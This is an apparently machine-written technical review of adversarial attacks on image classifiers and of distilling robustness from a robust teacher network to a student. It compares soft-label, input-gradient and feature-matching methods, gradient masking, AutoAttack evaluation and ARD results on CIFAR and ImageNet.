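# Distilling adversarial robustness from a teacher network: soft labels, input gradients and features compared

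## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and distillation

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small, fast network from a large one. A network is adversarially robust if it keeps classifying an image correctly after an attacker has altered the image slightly to cause a mistake. Ordinary training does not make a network robust, and the training that does is slow. Researchers have therefore tried to distil robustness, so that many students can learn it from one robust teacher. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which take an image and return a probability for each of a fixed set of classes.

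### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Take an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$. An adversarial example is an altered image $x'$ that the network misclassifies even though $x'$ lies within a fixed distance of $x$. For the most common distance, the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give comes to three conditions:

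$$\arg\max_k\, p_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and the norm in the middle is the largest change to any one of them. The perturbation limit $\epsilon$ is commonly set to 8/255. A digital image stores each colour of each pixel as a level from 0 to 255, so under this limit no level may change by more than 8. Some experiments instead limit the Euclidean distance or the number of changed pixels. Robustness under one of these measures does not guarantee robustness under another.

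An attacker finds $x'$ by optimisation. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ of a network with weights $\theta$ is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the loss depends on each weight during training, can just as well compute how it depends on each pixel. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of this gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form:

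$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255, each step moves every pixel value up or down by two levels, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 such points around each of several images, the final losses were very close together, which led them to conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

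Experimenters report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated limit. The usual datasets are small. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 of the images used for testing. CIFAR-100 is harder, with a hundred classes. ImageNet has larger photographs and a thousand classes.

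Three networks also recur: ResNet-18, which is mid-sized; WideResNet-34-10, a large network that often serves as the teacher; and MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* that the WideResNet has about 20 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2 and requires about 70 times as much arithmetic. A ResNet-18 that they trained in the ordinary way classified 94.75% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

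### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard remedy is to train on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, with the attacked image in place of the clean one and the correct label unchanged. On CIFAR-10, their network, trained with seven PGD steps at a perturbation limit of 8/255, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

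Adversarial training is also slow. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each PGD step needs another pair of passes, because the attack must recompute the gradient at the point it has just reached. A $K$-step attack therefore brings the total to $K+1$ pairs of passes per training step, or eight for the seven-step attack. The trainer cannot make the adversarial examples once and store them, because they have to fool the current network, which changes during training. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) found that adversarial training took about seven times as long as ordinary training, and they point out that it must be repeated whenever someone changes the architecture.

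Cutting $K$ to one can leave a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks. At larger perturbation limits, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM overfitted to that single-step attack and had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks trained against PGD collapsed into predicting the same class for every image, even though ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Distillation is appealing in good part because adversarial training works worst for the networks that most need to be small and use little computation.

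A widely used variant, TRADES, makes the tension between clean and robust accuracy explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can push them across. The TRADES loss has one term for each. In the form used for many classes it is

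$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities agree. It penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Its target is the network's own output on the clean image, so it needs no label. The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

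Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness can come from the problem itself rather than from a defect of training. The correct class alternates along a line in intervals of width $\epsilon$. The best classifier for clean data makes no errors on it, but an attacker can fool that classifier at every point. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

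### Distillation, temperature and the t-squared factor

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the usual form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They observed that the probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong classes carry information. In their example, a classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, yet one far higher than it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" alone does not convey this, so they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels.

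The difficulty is that a good classifier's probabilities are nearly all zeros and ones. Hinton and colleagues deal with this by changing the softmax, the function that turns the network's final scores (the logits $z_i$) into probabilities. They divide the logits by a temperature $t$ first:

$$p_i^{t}(x) = \frac{\exp(z_i(x)/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x)/t)}$$

In normal use $t$ is 1. Suppose the logits for three classes are (6, 2, 0). At temperature 1 the probabilities are about (0.98, 0.02, 0.00), almost the same as the bare label. At temperature 4 the logits are divided by 4 to give (1.5, 0.5, 0), and the probabilities become about (0.63, 0.23, 0.14). The order of the classes is the same, but the second and third classes contribute enough to the loss for the student to learn from them.

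The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to temperature 1 afterwards. Where correct labels exist, a second term uses them:

$$L_{\mathrm{KD}} = \alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{t}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{t}(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S(x), y\big)$$

The subscripts stand for teacher and student, and $\alpha$ divides the weight between imitating the teacher and fitting the label. At $\alpha = 1$ the loss does not use the label, so the student can be trained on unlabelled images.

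The factor $t^2$ keeps the balance between the soft labels and the correct labels stable as the temperature changes. The derivative of the KL term with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is $(p_{S,i}^{t} - p_{T,i}^{t})/t$. At high temperature both sets of probabilities flatten out, which adds a second factor of $1/t$. If each network's logits average zero, the difference in the bracket is close to $(z_i - v_i)/(Nt)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ the number of classes. The gradient is then about $(z_i - v_i)/(Nt^2)$, so distillation at high temperature amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly. Without the factor $t^2$, doubling an already high temperature would cut the gradient from the soft labels to about a quarter while leaving the gradient from the correct labels unchanged.

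On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors, a smaller one trained alone made 146, and the smaller one trained with the large one's soft labels at temperature 20 made 74. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so its only information about 3s was the small probability that the soft labels gave them on images of other digits. After they adjusted a single bias value, the student correctly classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

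### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

If soft labels carry this much information about how a teacher generalises, they might also make a network harder to attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested this idea, which they called defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network at a high temperature, computed its soft labels on the training images, trained a second network with the same architecture on those labels at the same temperature, and then ran the second network at temperature 1. Neither network was trained on adversarial examples. They expected soft labels to give a smoother function, one whose output changes little under small changes to the input.

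Defensive distillation appeared to work very well. Papernot and colleagues tested it against an attack that makes large changes to a few pixel values, at most 112. Distillation at temperature 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little change in clean accuracy. It also shrank the gradients that the attack relies on by factors of up to $10^{30}$. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also held against FGSM.

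Tiny gradients made defensive distillation look robust. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained with its logits divided by 100 can still fit its targets by making the logits about 100 times larger. They found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in the distilled one. The logits are no longer divided by 100 at test time, so the softmax receives very large values and its output sticks at zero or one, where its gradients are tiny.

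A small example shows what this does to an attacker. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the logits are (60, 30, 0) and the first class is correct, $p_y$ at temperature 1 falls short of 1 by about $10^{-13}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent so small a shortfall, so it rounds $p_y - 1$ to exactly zero. The second class keeps a weight of about $10^{-13}$, but that also rounds to zero once the gap between the logits passes roughly 100. The gradient is then zero, and an attack that relies on its sign cannot use it. If the logits are divided by 30, the softmax receives (2, 1, 0) and returns about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The gradient component for the correct class, taken with respect to the divided logit, is then about −0.33, which gives the attack a usable sign again. The division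 does not change the network's decision on any image, so it creates no new adversarial examples.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature and made two smaller changes to the attack. They then made the distilled MNIST network assign a wrong class of their choosing to 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they attacked the logits instead of the probabilities and succeeded on every image under three different distance measures. The size of the perturbation they needed did not depend on the distillation temperature (the correlation was −0.05). Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one. FGSM kept failing even after they divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not say why. Distillation also failed to produce robustness with a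 modern architecture. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, which had no robustness to pass on, into another ResNet-18 at temperature 30, the student had 94.92% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

This kind of failure is called gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on it.

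They also list warning signs:

- a single-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access;
- an attack with no perturbation limit still fails on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

These signs are useful, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five do not cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still mask gradients.

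### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

By 2020, then, a robust accuracy figure was only as good as the attack behind it, and each paper tuned its own. Croce and Hein traced many inflated figures to PGD itself. Its fixed step size often suits the network badly, and its cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the logits, as in the example above. They replaced the cross-entropy with a ratio:

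$$R(x, y) = \frac{z_{\mathrm{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For (60, 30, 0) and for (2, 1, 0) the value is the same, −0.5. Inflating the logits no longer hides anything.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a form of the ratio loss aimed at a particular wrong class. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

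Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and 13 were more than 10 percentage points lower. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0% under the ratio version. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It became widely used largely because it needs no tuning, which makes figures from different papers comparable and gives researchers less room to test their own defences weakly.

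Sound defences also proved slightly less robust under AutoAttack than reported. The TRADES network fell from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues from 47.04% to 44.04%. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD is therefore not directly comparable with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and a gain of two or three points between the two measures is not evidence of a better defence.

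### What a student can copy

Every quantity that matters for distillation lies on one path through the network:

```
image x → hidden layers → features g(x) → logits z(x) → probabilities p(x) → loss L
   ↑                                                                            │
   └──────────────────── input gradient, by backpropagation ────────────────────┘
```

The teacher's output probabilities are the easiest thing for the student to copy. Copying them is ordinary distillation with a robust teacher, done either on clean images or, in adversarial distillation, on images attacked anew at each training step.

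The input gradient describes how the teacher's loss changes with small changes in each pixel. Attackers exploit this sensitivity, so a student with the same gradients should respond to those changes in a similar way. Training the student to match them requires double backpropagation, which means differentiating a loss that already contains a gradient. By the chain-rule formula above, the teacher's input gradient is close to zero on images where the teacher is very confident, which gives the student little to match.

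The features, which lie in between, are the activations of the last hidden layer (also called the penultimate layer), from which the network computes its logits. Vaishnavi and colleagues assume that adversarial training leads a network to rely on features that small perturbations cannot easily flip. They add a term to the student's loss that measures the distance between the student's features and the teacher's on clean images.

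## Copying a robust teacher's soft labels on clean images

Ordinary distillation from a robust teacher is the least compute-intensive way to pass on robustness, since it involves no attacks on the student during training. Goldblum and colleagues tried this before they used attacked images. A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns to estimate the probability of each class for images like those in its training set. Attacked images differ from clean ones, so the researchers suspected that an ordinary teacher would estimate these probabilities badly on attacked images and that an adversarially trained teacher would do better. A student might then inherit the better estimates.

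### The loss and the cost

Goldblum and colleagues used the distillation loss of Hinton and colleagues and set $\alpha$ to 1 in most runs. The term for the correct label then disappears:

$$L(\theta) = t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{t}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{t}(x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's weights, and the teacher's weights stay fixed. The formula contains neither a label $y$ nor a perturbation $\delta$, so labels affect the student only through the teacher, which was trained with them.

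On CIFAR-10, each student trained for 200 passes through the data at temperature 30, with random crops and horizontal flips. Training a MobileNetV2 student this way took 5.13 hours on a single graphics card, excluding the time to train the teacher, compared with 41.09 hours for adversarial training of the same network with a ten-step attack.

### Where robustness transfers and where it does not

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, both in per cent. All the students trained on clean images with $\alpha = 1$.

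| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75 / 0.00 | MobileNetV2 | 93.53 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54 / 44.46 | ResNet-18 | 76.13 / 40.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54 / 44.46 | MobileNetV2 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92 / 56.61 | MobileNetV2 | 85.60 / 21.69 |
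| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 84.41 / 45.75 | MobileNetV2 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 59.90 / 28.36 | MobileNetV2 | 25.54 / 1.30 |

MobileNetV2 kept 86% of the teacher's robust accuracy when it was distilled from the robust ResNet-18 using only clean images. When it was distilled from an ordinary ResNet-18, it had no robust accuracy, so the robustness came from the teacher rather than from distillation itself.

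The robust ResNet-18 was a weak teacher, though. When Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 adversarially without a teacher, it reached 80.50% clean and 46.90% robust accuracy, beating the ResNet-18 on both measures with about a fifth of the parameters. Distilling into MobileNetV2 on clean images took about an eighth as long as training it adversarially, but left it almost nine points less robust.

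The more robust teachers produced less robust students. The TRADES WideResNet was twelve points more robust than the ResNet-18, but its student was more than sixteen points less robust than the ResNet-18's. The adversarially trained WideResNet passed on almost no robustness. Its student had 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points more than the teacher and about one point less than the student of the ordinary ResNet-18. Although trained without true labels, the student was much like an ordinarily trained network, accurate on clean images and easy to attack. The teacher's soft labels evidently conveyed which class each image belonged to without making the student recognise the class in the teacher's robust way.

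On CIFAR-100 the student reached only 25.54% clean accuracy. Giving the correct labels a weight of 5% ($\alpha = 0.95$) raised this to 75.94%, far above the teacher's 59.90%, but cut robust accuracy to 0.02%, and to zero at $\alpha = 0.93$.

### Why agreement on clean images guarantees so little

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) explain in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* why even perfect distillation may not produce a robust student. Let $h(x)$ be the difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs. Perfect distillation makes $h$ zero at every training image, but it does not constrain how $h$ changes around those images, where adversarial examples lie.

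A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers and the student computes

$$f_S(x) = f_T(x) + c\,\sin(\pi x)$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the student matches the teacher on all the training data and its distillation loss is zero. But its slope at those points differs from the teacher's by $\pi c$, and $c$ can be arbitrarily large. A student with zero distillation loss can therefore be very sensitive to small input changes even when its teacher barely responds to them.

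This argument rules out a guarantee. It does not predict that every student will fail, because real networks do not fit all functions equally easily, and each additional training point excludes some of the functions that fit the others. The experiments with data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, support this view. Without augmentation, Goldblum and colleagues obtained a MobileNetV2 student with 32.05% robust accuracy. Horizontal flips raised it to 35.39%, random crops to 37.31%, and both together to 38.21%. Their explanation is that the student sees the teacher's behaviour at more points. (Their caption names a WideResNet as the teacher, but the last figure is the one they report for the robust ResNet-18.)

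Goldblum and colleagues also trained the student on adversarial examples made against the teacher. This slowed training considerably and brought robust accuracy only to 38.33%, although if more training points help, those within the attacker's reach might be expected to help most. One likely reason is that these examples exploit the teacher's weaknesses, while an attacker looks for the student's.

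### The weight on the correct labels

Hinton and colleagues recommended adding the correct labels to the loss, and most users of distillation do so. For robustness this is harmful. With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher and MobileNetV2 as student, Goldblum and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10:

| $\alpha$ (weight on soft labels) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
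| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.86 | 82.93 | 91.58 | 92.34 | 92.33 | 92.14 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 38.21 | 28.36 | 9.65 | 7.96 | 7.54 | 2.73 |

A weight of 1% on the correct labels lowered robust accuracy by ten points, and a weight of 5% lowered it by almost thirty. Clean accuracy rose by fifteen points over the same range. The label term rewards any pattern that predicts the class on clean images, including patterns that a small perturbation can erase. A robust teacher has learned not to rely on those patterns, which lowers its clean accuracy somewhat.

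The collapse looks less abrupt given how the code weights the two terms. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in the code for *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* that PyTorch, the software library that Goldblum and colleagues used, by default averages the terms of the KL divergence over the classes, whereas the formula sums them. This makes the soft-label term ten times too small on CIFAR-10 and a hundred times too small on CIFAR-100. If the clean-image experiments used the same code, $\alpha = 0.95$ gave the soft labels about twice the weight of the correct labels on CIFAR-10, instead of 19 times. On CIFAR-100 it gave them about a fifth of the weight, so the correct labels dominated. At $\alpha = 1$ the error only shrinks the whole loss, which acts much like a lower learning rate. This may partly explain why the CIFAR-100 student learned so little.

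Shao and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave soft labels and correct labels equal weight. Their teacher, a TRADES WideResNet, had 56.68% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255, while their MobileNetV2 student had 5.97% robust accuracy and 92.56% clean accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues had obtained 21.69% robust accuracy from a nearly identical teacher without using the correct labels. Shao and colleagues' student did resist very weak attacks better than a MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher, classifying 42.74% of attacked images correctly at a limit of 1/255, compared with 7.43%.

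On ImageNet, the student gained no robustness from the teacher's soft labels. Shao and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 teacher had 59.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps between pixel levels. Its ResNet-18 student had 1.5%, compared with 2.0% for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher.

### Does the training temperature hide the student's weakness?

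The temperature made much less difference than $\alpha$. With the same ResNet-18 teacher and $\alpha = 1$, Goldblum and colleagues reported:

| Temperature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.37% | 35.44% |
| 10 | 78.10% | 38.55% |
| 30 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 50 | 76.28% | 38.50% |
| 100 | 76.44% | 38.65% |

All of these figures come from attacks at temperature 1, which leaves the logits undivided. Defensive distillation looked robust under such attacks because of gradient masking, so these students' apparent robustness may also be due to it.

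Vaishnavi and colleagues repeated the distillation with $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, training both teacher and student at temperature 30. Under attacks at temperature 1, the student seemed somewhat robust, much as Goldblum and colleagues had reported. When Vaishnavi and colleagues divided the logits by 30 during the attack, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18's student fell to 2.83%, compared with 51.15% for its teacher under 20-step PGD. The student of VGG11, an older and simpler network, had 20.89%, compared with 47.67% for its teacher. They attributed the difference between the two attacks to vanishing gradients and concluded that ordinary distillation cannot feasibly transfer robustness.

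Inflated logits can explain this. A teacher trained at temperature 30 fits its targets after its logits are divided by 30, so the undivided logits grow to about 30 times their usual size. If the teacher's softened probabilities for an image are (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), a student that matches them at temperature 30 needs logits of (60, 30, 0), or these values with the same constant added to all three. As in the gradient masking example above, which has the same logits, the input gradient nearly vanishes at temperature 1 and becomes usable again once the attacker divides the logits by 30.

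Whether this happened to the students of Goldblum and colleagues depends on how they trained the teachers. They used the methods of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, neither of which divides the logits by a temperature. Suppose such a teacher has logits (2, 1, 0). At temperature 30, its probabilities are about (0.345, 0.333, 0.322). Because the loss divides both networks' logits by the same number, the student matches these probabilities exactly only if its own logits are also (2, 1, 0) plus a constant. The student therefore learns logits on the same scale as the teacher's at any temperature. If the teacher's gradients are usable at temperature 1, a student that closely copies its outputs should have usable gradients too. On this reasoning, the temperature at which Vaishnavi and colleagues trained the teacher inflated the logits in the re-test.

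The temperature table fits this account. The objection does not apply to a student distilled at temperature 1, because it is trained and attacked at the same temperature. That student still reached 35.44% robust accuracy, less than three points below the student distilled at 30. Robust accuracy hardly changed between temperatures 10 and 100, whereas masking caused by inflated logits should have grown with the temperature. The students of the ordinary ResNet-18 were also trained at temperature 30, and the same attack succeeded against them on every image. If a high distillation temperature were enough to hide adversarial examples, those students would have looked robust too.

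This objection doesn't apply to the students at temperature 1, but the 35.44% figure may still be too high. It was measured with 20-step PGD using the cross-entropy loss, which Croce and Hein showed can overstate robustness for reasons unrelated to distillation. Goldblum and colleagues ran harder attacks, including PGD with 1,000 steps and PGD with 100 random restarts, on students trained with attacked images and on adversarially trained networks, but not on the clean-image students.

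### How far the re-test carries over

Vaishnavi and colleagues changed the limit on the attack as well as the temperature. Their attacker could alter an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.0, while Goldblum and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value. This difference probably does not explain the collapse, because the two tests are about equally hard for a network trained to withstand them. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 48.49% robust accuracy under the Euclidean limit and 48.38% when trained and tested at 8/255 per pixel value.

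They also used a stronger attack, AutoPGD (the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its step size), with 50 steps and ten random restarts. This may explain some of the fall, but it cannot explain the difference they saw between attacks at temperature 1 and at temperature 30.

The student matters more, because Vaishnavi and colleagues distilled into a ResNet-50, which is larger than a ResNet-18, whereas Goldblum and colleagues never used a student larger than its teacher. A larger network may be able to reproduce the same soft labels in more ways, including fragile ones. The ResNet-50 also trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 200. The code that Vaishnavi and colleagues released includes a script for this kind of distillation only under the Euclidean limit, so they did not test the original MobileNetV2 experiment at 8/255.

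The re-test is therefore good evidence that clean-image distillation can fail badly even with a robust ResNet-18 as teacher, the kind that had worked best for Goldblum and colleagues. It is weaker evidence that their 38.21% did not reflect real robustness. In both studies, a less robust teacher could produce a more robust student. VGG11 passed on far more robustness than the ResNet-18 in the re-test, and the ResNet-18 passed on more than either WideResNet in the original study.

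### Tests with stronger attacks

AutoAttack could settle much of the dispute, because inflated logits do not distort its results. However, there seems to be no published AutoAttack figure for a student trained only on clean images and soft labels. Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their ImageNet students but left out the plainly distilled one. More recent distillation papers, such as *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), routinely use AutoAttack, but their students train on attacked images.

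Clean-image distillation still has advocates. Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, train four copies of a small network adversarially, each against a different attack, and distil all four into one student on clean images. They weight each teacher by how closely its logits point in the same direction as the student's:

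$$w_i = \frac{1+\cos(v, z_i)}{\sum_j \big(1+\cos(v, z_j)\big)}$$

where $v$ holds the student's logits and $z_i$ those of teacher $i$. They describe this as favouring the more reliable teacher for each image, though the formula measures agreement with the student and not whether the teacher is right. They report that the student resists all four attacks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small grey images of clothing. Their workshop paper of August 2026, *Trustworthy Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, adds CIFAR-10.

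There are reasons to be cautious about the CIFAR-10 result. Ullah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, which gives the correct labels more than twice the weight of the soft labels, but Goldblum and colleagues' students had already lost nearly all their robustness when $\alpha$ was 0.5. The attacks are FGSM, two variants of it that add a random perturbation, and PGD. The stated perturbation limits run from 0.1 to 0.3, roughly three to ten times the usual 8/255. In most of the experiments above, adversarially trained networks have less than 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so high accuracy at these much larger limits would be a reason to check for gradient masking.

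## Copying soft labels on attacked images: ARD and its successors

Distillation on clean images trains the student to match the teacher on those images, but not on slightly altered versions of them, which include adversarial examples. To address this, Goldblum and colleagues introduced adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which attacks the student at every training step and trains it to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. Most later work on soft labels uses variants of this method.

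### ARD's loss and algorithm

ARD minimises

$$\alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{t}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{t}(x')\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S^{t}(x), y\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S^{t}(x'), y\big)$$

The main change from the ordinary distillation loss is that the student's probabilities in the first term come from the attacked image $x'$. (Papers write the two arguments of the KL divergence in either order, even for this same loss. The formulas here put the target first.)

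Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the teacher's softened probabilities on the clean images.
2. Run a ten-step PGD attack on the student, which alters each image so as to raise the student's cross-entropy on the correct label.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities on each clean image and the student's on the attacked one. If $\alpha$ is below 1, add the cross-entropy on the clean image.
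4. Update the student's weights to reduce this loss. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Goldblum and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in most runs, which removes the second term. The label $y$ is then used only in the attack, which perturbs the image to move the student's prediction away from $y$. The student's training targets come only from the teacher, so if the teacher misclassifies a clean image, the student is trained to make the same mistake.

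ARD runs the teacher only on unattacked images. The trainer can therefore compute the teacher's outputs once and store them, although each randomly cropped or flipped copy of an image needs its own output.

Soft labels limit how far adversarial training widens the gaps between logits. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove that for a given attacked image the KL term differs from the cross-entropy with soft labels only by a constant. At temperature 1, its derivative with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is $p_{S,i}(x') - p_{T,i}(x)$. Ordinary adversarial training has a 1 or a 0 in place of $p_{T,i}(x)$, so a network can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the correct logit and the others. Under ARD, the gap between classes $i$ and $j$ that minimizes the loss is $\log(p_{T,i}/p_{T,j})$. If the teacher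 gives two classes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, this gap is about 1.67, and a wider one raises the loss. Training therefore does not push the logits up indefinitely, whereas in defensive distillation inflated logits masked the gradients.

### How much of the robustness comes from the teacher

Goldblum and colleagues obtained these results under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255:

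| Dataset | Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | adversarial, no teacher | 80.50 | 46.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | TRADES, no teacher | 83.59 | 44.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | ARD, TRADES WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 82.63 | 50.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | ARD, robust ResNet-18 teacher | 79.47 | 50.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | ARD, ordinary ResNet-18 teacher | 84.18 | 44.61 |
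| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | adversarial, no teacher | 76.54 | 44.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ARD, the ResNet-18 above as teacher | 79.49 | 51.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | adversarial, no teacher | 55.62 | 22.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | ARD, robust WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 55.47 | 27.64 |

With ARD, the student of the TRADES WideResNet reached 50.42% robust accuracy, up from 21.69% when distilled on clean images. This was 3.5 points higher than the same student network reached with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, distillation on clean images produced a student with 1.30% robust accuracy, while the ARD student came within a point of its teacher's 28.36%. The CIFAR-100 run used $\alpha = 0.93$, which leaves some weight on the correct labels, because this helps on harder datasets.

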